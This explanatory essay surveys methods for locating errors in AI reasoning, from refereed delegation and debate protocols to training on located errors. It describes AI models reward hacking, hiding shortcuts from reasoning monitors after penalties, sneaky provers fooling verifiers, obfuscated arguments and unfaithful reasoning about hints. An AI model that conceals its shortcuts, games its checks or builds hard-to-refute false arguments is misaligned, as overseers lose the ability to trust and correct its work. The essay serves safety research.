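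Sometimes a checker should report that a run is not worth continuing. In all 47 runs, Shen and colleagues could identify a point after which the agent had almost no chance of success. They also calculated what would happen if an overseer stopped runs and used the remaining budget for a fresh start. Stopping when a fresh start had become clearly more promising raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. Stopping at the step that one of the four models had named as the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the models also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. Two of the models did so in 8 out of 10 such runs.

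## Arguments built to hide their flaw

Most of the errors discussed so far were honest mistakes. A model can also arrange an argument so that its flaw is hard to find, either on purpose or because training has rewarded it for persuading its judges. A checker who knows less than the model then seems unlikely to find the flaw. One response is to bring in a second powerful party with a reason to expose the first, and let a weak judge use their disagreement to locate the flaw. This works very well for computations, but for arguments in words, the guarantees so far cover only arguments whose conclusions still hold when a few steps are wrong.

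### Two versions of the same computation

Suppose a client with little computing power pays two companies to run the same long program, and they return different results. Both runs started from the same state, so at some step they must have gone from the same state to two different ones. At least one company got that step wrong. In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed how a referee can find this step without running the program. They called the method refereed delegation.

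1. The referee asks both companies for a hash of their state after step 512. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice comes out different whenever the states differ.
2. If the hashes match, the first disagreement lies in the second half of the program. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
3. The referee repeats the test on the half that contains the disagreement. Ten comparisons leave a single step.
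4. The referee redoes that step and rejects any company that got it wrong.

Binary search was little help to a person checking a single trace, because testing the first half meant reading it. Here there is a second party, so the referee can run each test by comparing two hashes, which takes almost no work. A program with a million steps needs only 20 comparisons.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt the method to machine learning, where the program may be the training of a language model. The state then includes all the model's parameters, which can take up many gigabytes, and hashing it after every training step would take too long. Each company therefore saves a limited number of checkpoints, say 20. The referee compares the two lists of hashes to find the first interval that ends in disagreement. The companies rerun that interval with finer checkpoints, and so on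 until one training step remains. Three rounds cover 8,000 steps, and each company reruns less than 6% of the training. (Verde compares whole lists instead of halving the range because the lists are so short.)

One training step is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde breaks it into separate operations, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one that the two companies report differently. If they agree on its inputs but not on its output, the referee reruns it, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The companies can't change their reported results during the dispute, because the hash of each training step commits them to the result of every operation in it.

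Nobody needs to repair the error, since the honest company has already supplied the right result. But this requires at least one honest company. If both cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. If they cheat in the same way, there is no dispute to resolve. Arun and colleagues therefore want companies that are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for example by renting the same data centre.

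The method also requires honest companies to get the same result down to the last bit, which ordinary hardware doesn't guarantee. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding 0.004 to 0.004 first and then 1.00 gives 1.01. Different graphics processors add in different orders, so two honest companies could end up in a dispute. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of operations that fixes the order. It lengthened the training of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% on one processor and by 374% on a smaller one. They still estimate that the whole method takes less than ten times the computation of running the program once, whereas a cryptographic proof of correctness takes at least 10,000 times the computation of a single run.

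Disagreement can also guide a judge when the question isn't about a program. In *Refereed Learning* (2026), Canetti, Linder and Wagaman consider a researcher who must choose the more accurate of two models that predict how proteins interact, when checking each prediction takes an expensive experiment. Two parties supply the data, and one of them is honest. If they report different results for an experiment, the researcher runs that experiment and from then on believes whoever was right. This is enough to choose a model nearly as accurate as the better one. However, the honest party may need an impractical amount of computation.

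### Debate as a search through an argument

Refereed delegation establishes whether a company ran a program correctly, and the program defines what counts as correct. Most arguments have no such definition. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar search for questions that only human judgement can settle. Two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards each for winning.

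In recursive debate, Alice supports an answer with several subclaims and Bob picks one to dispute. Alice supports that one with further subclaims, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large code change, and Bob objects that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step. Bob disputes the step that calls a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

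*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates they organised at OpenAI in 2019, gives an example in which a dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, and then to the claim that there are two between 5 and 10. The judge only has to see that 7 is the one prime in that range. About 20 rounds would be enough for numbers up to a million.

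Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to short computations can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an exponentially long time. With one AI system and no opponent, the judge can settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof. But the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which subclaim is false. When the debate is about a simulation, the simulation must also be deterministic, much as Verde needs results that companies can reproduce exactly.

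### What happened when people debated

Barnes and colleagues tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. They used short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, the other defended a wrong one, and a judge who knew less physics had to choose between them. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, because training against a judge who only slightly favored honest debaters could still reward good liars.

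Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then limited each round to one specific claim, which made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous wording.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, displaces more water and makes the tub overflow. The argument relied on two meanings of "the iceberg". The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. An increase in the water displaced by the ice and air together would make it overflow, but there is no such increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged, and the honest side didn't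 have enough words to explain the trick.

The researchers' remedy was to let the honest side cross-examine a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked. If its answer contradicts what the opponent says later, the honest side can show the judge both statements. (For human debaters, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.) Cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples.

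They had no remedy when the honest side suspected an argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. In one example, Beth Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. The dishonest side argued for one of the pipes using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. As the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because without friction a difference between the pipes would have allowed a perpetual motion machine. But Barnes couldn't say which step of the argument was false.

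### When both sides know there is a flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with very few false steps that neither side can locate. Both sides may still know that the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

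They also give a recipe in formal logic. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A, B and C be statements that each have an even chance of being true, as far as either debater knows. Here, "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. The dishonest debater claims that A is true and that A implies F, then supports each of these with two more claims. Exactly one of the four supporting claims is false.

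| If the facts are | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | If B implies A, then A |
| A true, C true | C implies that A implies F |
| A true, C false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

Since the debaters don't know the facts, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims and halves that chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. In refereed delegation, ten comparisons find one faulty step among 1,024, because each comparison reveals which half contains it. Here Bob has to guess which half every time, so he reaches the false claim in only one debate out of 1,024.

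The judge cannot simply distrust any argument that its opponent calls suspicious, because many sound arguments are also long and depend on every step. One honest physics argument had grown to about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. A dishonest Bob can say that such an argument contains a mistake somewhere, just as an honest Bob says of an obfuscated one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a dispute about how likely it is to contain a mistake, and steps that nearly always hold up when checked.

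Barnes and Christiano point out a case in which the judge might do better. A quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can still claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these two claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which. He might still convince the judge that factoring is much harder than following the proof behind the quick test, so failing to find a mistake in Alice's argument is weaker evidence that it is correct than failing to find one in his. In the physics debates, the suspicious features were harder to put into words. An expert may only have a feeling, from experience, that a problem looks messy when approached a certain way. The researchers did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the physics arguments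 may have been less obscure than they seemed.

They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that its conclusion could be false only if it contained many errors.

Another solution is for Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person can judge, so that no flaw stays hidden. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this is often impractical. An AI system may reach its answer through a fairly short argument that only another AI system can follow, while the version people can judge is far too long to produce.

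### Making Alice find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, still breaks claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to say which one is false. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more probable Bob considers Alice's answer.
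2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together they imply a probability for the current claim, which may differ from the one Bob gave before.
4. If the two differ in the direction that Alice predicted, Alice gains and Bob loses. If they differ in the other direction, Alice loses and Bob gains.
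5. Alice chooses the subclaim to pursue, and steps 2 to 4 begin again with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of the probability implied in step 3.

If *p* is Bob's earlier probability and *m* the one that the subclaims imply, Alice's average reward for the round is

*ws*(*m* − *p*)

where *s* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if Alice said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* grows from round to round. For example, suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 30% and Alice says that this is too low. If Bob's estimates for the subclaims then imply 80%, Alice gains 0.5*w*. Bob can avoid this loss by giving some true subclaims probabilities that are too low, but then Alice can pursue one of those. In the end Bob must either become inconsistent or face the human judge.

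Suppose an obfuscated argument has 100 subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. Bob can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true, but the conclusion has no chance because it needs all 100. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth of a point. Alice therefore has almost nothing to gain, and Bob wins by rejecting the false conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. In recursive debate, Alice would win because nobody can find the flaw.

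### What stability demands

A dishonest Bob can say the same thing about a sound argument with 100 necessary steps. Each estimate is again off by only one point, but the conclusion Bob rejects is now true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called stability. Suppose Bob's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth. The breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the probability of getting the conclusion wrong is then at most ρε. In the 100-step argument, errors of 0.01 are enough to guarantee a wrong conclusion, so ρ is 100. For a conclusion that rests on a large majority of the evidence, ρ can be as low as 4.

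The 2025 version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given whether others are true, and this made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, repaired it and became co-authors. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. It proves two guarantees for a debate of *d* rounds.

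*Completeness* guarantees that if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable way to break down each claim, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), however powerful Bob is. The weight *w* grows by a factor of ρ each round so that her gain when Bob finally errs outweighs all her earlier losses.

*Soundness* means that, whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has a reply that limits Alice's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time gets at most about 60% of what a fully honest Alice could. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable, so although the protocol can reject good arguments, Alice can't gain from bad ones in the long run.

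The soundness guarantee has several limits. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs his estimates with a procedure that needs the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find estimates that are as good. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the result of a single debate may be wrong.

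A further drawback is that Bob can win without anyone having found the false step, so an overseer can't rely on the protocol to locate the error for repair. The protocol does give Alice a reason to avoid obfuscated arguments, which is its purpose in training.

### Checking a subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol that does lead to a false subclaim. Bob picks subclaims at random, with odds that depend on how much the conclusion relies on each one.

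1. Alice answers the question, breaks it into subclaims and states whether each is true. By a rule that everyone has accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, these statements must imply Alice's answer.
2. Bob calculates how easily errors in the subclaims could overturn the answer. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to break it down in the same way.
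4. After *d* rounds, a human judges the subclaim that remains. Alice wins if the verdict matches what Alice said about it.

Suppose Alice argues that a statistical method is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. She claims that 66 do. If there is no such majority, at most 49 do, so she must have lied about at least 17 of the 66. A paper drawn at random from the 66 therefore has about a one in four chance of exposing a lie. If Alice claims only 50, one lie is enough to create the majority, and Bob, who is checking her argument, has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

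The table extends the example to claims in between. The last column assumes that Alice lies as little as possible and that Bob never draws the same paper twice.

| Supporting papers claimed (of 99) | Lies needed for a false majority | Chance that one random check finds a lie | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 10 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 14 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 21 |
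| 50 | 1 | 2% | 48 |

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each one is a sensitive block by itself, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50.

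Bob draws each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all subclaims. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, since correcting them would overturn the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so Bob draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When he does, Alice has to defend that false subclaim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. Over *d* rounds, the probability that Bob reaches a false statement the judge can check is at least 1/ρ^*d*.

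Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or even how likely they are to be false. For a simple rule such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could do the calculation and the drawing, so there would be no worry that two AI systems might collude.

Li and colleagues prove that fractional block sensitivity equals the corrected stability measure, so their protocol covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees are stronger because they hold for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's and could be complicated.

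### How many judgements it takes

With ρ = 4, 99 subclaims per round and three rounds, checking Alice's whole argument would require a human to judge 99³ = 970,299 statements. One run of the random protocol requires one judgement and exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64. Catching Alice would take at most 64 runs on average, and 191 runs would catch her with at least 95% probability.

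The saving depends on a low ρ and a small number of rounds. If every step in an argument is necessary, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and random checking saves nothing. Even with ρ = 4, ten rounds would raise the average to about a million runs.

A cleverer protocol can't reduce these numbers much. Li and colleagues prove that any checker that is right with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^*d* human judgements, where ρ is taken at its minimum over the argument. For the example with ρ = 4 and three rounds, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58. This holds even if the checker sees the whole argument from the start and has Bob's honest help. With fewer judgements, there is always a different set of human verdicts that would reverse the conclusion and that the checker would probably miss.

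The lower bound assumes that the final questions are all different and that the checker can learn what the judge thinks only by asking. Protocols in other areas of computer science get around such limits by using the internal structure of whatever answers the questions. Li and colleagues consider this implausible for people, because it would more or less require reading the code that implements human judgement.

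### Which arguments remain checkable

A weak judge can still find a hidden flaw in three kinds of material. The first is a computation that two parties can reproduce exactly, if one of them is honest. The second is an argument short enough for someone to check every step, even if a single wrong step would make it fail. An argument with ten necessary steps in a single round takes only ten judgements to check. The third is a long argument, such as a review of a large scientific literature, whose conclusion rests on more evidence than it needs and which doesn't go through too many rounds.

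Long mathematical proofs fail the stability condition because one false step can invalidate them. Lean can check them if someone writes them formally, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest. Neither method handles long, fragile arguments that nobody can formalise. For example, the case that a new machine is safe may depend on a hundred separate conditions, each a matter of judgement. The protocols will reject such a case whether it is true or false.

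How much this restriction loses depends on whether the author can find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. Alice needs only one stable way to break a claim down, and training should reward Alice for finding it. A programmer can similarly supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the code holds even if any one of them is in doubt. But some true claims may have no such support. If exactly 50 of 99 papers are correct and support a method, the only way to establish that majority is to check all 50. Li and colleagues call their restriction natural, since people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on a long series of uncertain judgements all being right. I agree for most purposes, but the restriction is poorly suited to emergencies and other cases where rejecting a true warning would be harmful.

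The theory also assumes that the human judge's verdict on each final statement is correct. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input, along with stability, among the things a developer would have to establish. Random checks can't correct a mistake that judges make consistently. If all 66 papers rely on the same faulty instrument and the judge doesn't know about it, every paper drawn for checking will pass.

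Occasional mistakes by the judge are also a problem. If one failed check is enough to reject an answer, a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements would reject a true answer 85% of the time over the 191 runs in the example. To keep that figure to 5%, the judge could make this mistake only about once in 3,700 judgements. Overseers could wait for several failed checks before rejecting an answer, but they would need many more runs. In the OpenAI physics debates, judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably asking too much.

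A judge must also recognise whether the subclaims, if true, would establish the conclusion. Both protocols assume a reliable rule for combining subclaims. But the dishonest physics debaters often gained an advantage by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true, so a random check of those claims would not find a lie. Both papers are purely theoretical, so it remains unknown whether people can reject misleading breakdowns reliably enough for the guarantees to hold.

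## Training models on located errors

When a checker locates an error and the model rewrites from there, that answer improves, but the model doesn't change and may make the same mistake on the next problem. Developers can also train the model on many located errors so that it makes fewer mistakes. A wrong location spoils only one repair, but a kind of error that checkers regularly miss during training can become more common in everything the model writes afterwards.

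### What a step label adds to a verdict

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The reward usually depends on the final answer and applies equally to the whole reasoning trace. If a 20-step solution fails because of step 12, training discourages the 11 sound steps before it as much as the mistake. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part was responsible for the failure.

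Lightman and colleagues point out that a verdict of "wrong" is least informative on hard questions, because most attempts at them contain an error somewhere. If 95% of attempts fail, the verdict carries 0.07 bits of information (−log₂ 0.95), while naming the faulty step out of 20 equally likely ones carries 4.3 bits (log₂ 20).

Lightman and colleagues published their 800,000 labels as PRM800K, which covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They focused the labelling on solutions that a checker was likely to misjudge. They sampled many solutions to each problem, scored them with their best process reward model at the time, and gave labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labels on them were more useful for training than labels on obvious errors. They repeated this for ten rounds, retraining the reward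 model after each. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps were correct.

They estimated the benefit of this selection with a simulation in which a large reward model replaced the human labellers. Choosing convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. Repeated retraining was unstable in the simulation and didn't help.

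Training on step labels produced a reward model that was better at choosing correct solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose one of 100 solutions to each question, and its choice was correct 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so the gain came entirely from better selection. OmegaPRM later automated the labelling for problems with known answers.

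### Restarting from the model's own first error

In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) train the model that writes the solutions. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), turns backtracking into a training procedure.

1. The model attempts a problem, one step at a time, until an attempt ends in a wrong answer. An answer key supplies the verdict.
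2. The same model reads the failed attempt and names the first wrong step.
3. The program cuts the attempt just before that step, and the model continues from there four times.
4. Each continuation earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
5. Training makes the continuations that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It leaves the shared text before the cut alone.
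6. Four ordinary attempts from the beginning of the problem contribute to training in the same way.

If *r*ᵢ is the reward of continuation *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ)/σ

When one of four continuations is right, it gets a signal of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. When all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A good restart point is therefore one from which the model succeeds sometimes but not always.

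Samanta and colleagues prove that if a share *p* of the points a model reaches have real room for improvement, locating those points perfectly cuts the number of samples that the paper's bounds require by a factor of 1/*p*², or 25 when *p* is 0.2. The proof covers a single update of an idealised algorithm, so it gives a reason the method might work but no estimate of how well.

The main experiments used two models, trained on 400 olympiad problems and tested on ten sets of questions. The table gives scores for some of these sets, averaged over three training runs. The methods had about the same amount of compute.

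| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary training on answers | Restarts at random steps | Restarts at self-located errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, common sense | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, physics | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, common sense | 72.2% | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |
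| OLMo-3-7B, physics | 45.4% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 54.5% |

SRPO did best on seven of the ten sets with Qwen and on six with OLMo. Although Qwen trained on olympiad mathematics, it got no better at that and much better at physics, so some of the gain may come from something other than sounder reasoning, such as a habit of finishing with an answer in the expected form. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points for Qwen in physics. Restarting at random steps gave Qwen most of the benefit on the two other tests in the table but made OLMo worse, so the evidence that the location matters is stronger for OLMo. In a separate test on programming problems, OLMo reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast with SRPO as with either alternative.

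Samanta and colleagues then compared OLMo's choices in the programming test with those of a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. About half of OLMo's cuts came at or before the step that Claude named as the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the cut came after that step. Better locations would presumably make the training more effective, but nobody trained a model on Claude's locations in this study, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

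SRPO uses the error's location only to decide where to restart. The answer key alone determines the reward, so the model gains nothing by making errors in its trace hard to see. If the reward instead depended on whether a verifier finds an error, the model could gain by hiding them.

### How a penalty can hide errors

Suppose a model takes an illegitimate shortcut in 20 of 100 traces but mentions it in only 15. A verifier that reads the traces flags those 15. If training eliminates everything the verifier flags and leaves the other traces in their old proportions, about 6% of traces (5 of every 85) will still contain a shortcut, and none of them will mention it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training penalizes only the shortcuts the model mentions. If shortcuts also earn more reward than honest work, the unmentioned ones will become more common.

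Google came across this when a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

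If those signs track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Mentions fell, so an overseer who counted them would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

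Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found much the same in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating without ending it, and talk of cheating vanished from the reasoning. Such a penalty puts at risk the benefit of monitoring that reasoning. In the same research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating on software tests, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

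Those penalties were for cheating, but training can also favor honest mistakes that a checker misses, even though the model isn't trying to conceal anything. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment in which a model solving grade-school problems earned reward only for convincing a smaller verifier. With enough training against a weak verifier, fewer than 20% of the model's answers were right. Letting a model judge itself is no safer. In a test by *ScalePRM* (2025) of *Intuitor*, a method that rewards a model for its own certainty, rewards rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after 150 training steps as the model learned to be confidently wrong.

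Penalizing located errors could also teach a model to make fewer claims that a verifier can check. A verifier can mark "the rate is 20 litres a minute" as false, but it has much less to check in "after accounting for the flows, the tank takes 22.5 minutes", which doesn't state the rate.

### Training a verifier against a deliberate deceiver

Prover-verifier games are meant to turn this problem into training data for the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large "prover" and a much smaller verifier, both from the GPT-4 family, on grade-school problems with known answers.

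1. The verifier trains to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover gets a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are right and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. Training continues until the sneaky solutions fool the verifier about as well as right ones convince it.
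4. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and a fresh verifier starts the next round.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood all of these attacks, at least for the 8,000 training steps they lasted. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. Surprisingly, a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. That would be a reason not to rely on a very similar model to check a model's work.

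The sneaky prover's early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while its later ones were sound except for a subtle flaw, such as a sentence translated into the wrong equation. This makes the sneaky prover a useful source of practice material for locating errors. As the rounds went on, human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

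The helpful prover trained in the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to get answers right. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax. But the more accurate model's solutions became almost unreadable, and contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. Leaving located errors out of training therefore doesn't guarantee reasoning that people can check.

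Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid losing accuracy when making solutions checkable by splitting the work between two models. A solver is trained only for accuracy, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a verifier can check. With small models, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's own solutions and 22.3% for a version of the original prover-verifier game. Part of that gap may be because the prover in the original game could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check.

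Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, and 99.8% did. But the steps leading to that answer can differ from the solver's, so when a verifier finds a false step in the translation, the solver may never have taken that step.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) changes the game by applying it to single steps. One model corrupts correct steps in increasingly subtle ways, and another learns to spot the corrupted ones. Each error comes with its location because the program tracks which step it changed. *Neural Interactive Proofs* identifies important theoretical limitations in Kirchner and colleagues' protocol. The game in its current form also needs an answer key, so it offers little protection against obfuscated arguments about questions that nobody can settle.

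### When the marked step did not produce the answer

The written steps can differ from the reasoning that determined the answer even when no other model is involved. In 2025, Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Naru News reports that when the model changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about one time in four.

Suppose a hint points to a wrong answer, C, and the model writes a derivation of C with a false claim in step 3. A verifier that flags step 3 has located the error correctly. But if the hint determined the answer, the model may well derive C again when it redoes the work from that step, with a false claim somewhere else. Training on the error's location has the same weakness, because it makes that wording of step 3 less likely without changing the model's reliance on hints.

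One can test for this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model still answers C after someone corrects step 3, the false claim probably didn't lead it to that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a weaker test, in which another model predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning. This shows whether the reasoning supports the answer, but not whether the first model depended on it. The paper mainly argues that rewarding right answers doesn't ensure either of these.

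The mismatch matters more for training than for a single repair, because training aims to change whatever caused the error, while in a repair the overseer only needs a valid argument.

The mismatch could grow if new designs no longer require models to write out long chains of reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which lets it do some reasoning outside the usual written sequence. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write while reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because no test for it existed yet.

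### What to reward and what to leave alone

The most cautious policy is to use located errors only to repair answers and keep them out of training. Training then doesn't directly reward traces for looking clean, so verifiers remain a fair test of the model. But this policy gives up a precise training signal, and it may not fully protect traces, since Kirchner and colleagues found that training on answers alone can make solutions hard to read.

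A version with fewer drawbacks separates the model's rough reasoning from the argument it submits. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training a second model to turn that reasoning into a readable proof, since pressure on the reasoning itself could encourage a model to hide its intentions. Developers could then penalise errors located in the proof and leave the rough reasoning alone. If one model writes both, however, habits it learns from writing the proof could spread to its reasoning.

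Developers can also train against some verifiers and keep others out of training. Suppose two verifiers each flag 30% of traces before training. If the one used in training flags 5% afterwards and the other still flags 28%, the model has mostly learned to avoid the first verifier's flags. The held-out verifier should be of a different kind, because two copies of the same model will miss the same errors. Google could detect the silent shortcuts only because it had signs of them in the solutions as well as in the reasoning. A held-out verifier soon loses its independence if developers act on its results. A team that tries 20 versions of its training and keeps the one with the fewest flags has in effect trained against that verifier too.

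The third option is to reward repairs that pass a fresh check, instead of traces that draw no flags. If the reward is the improvement from the first attempt to the second, a model earns 1 for a wrong answer followed by a right one and 0 for two right answers, so it could learn to make mistakes just to fix them. SRPO avoids this by giving no credit for the failed attempt or the text before the cut. The check also has to be hard to fool. An answer key, hidden software tests or Lean would work, but a model's overall impression of the repair would not, given how often Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the uncorrected version in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test.

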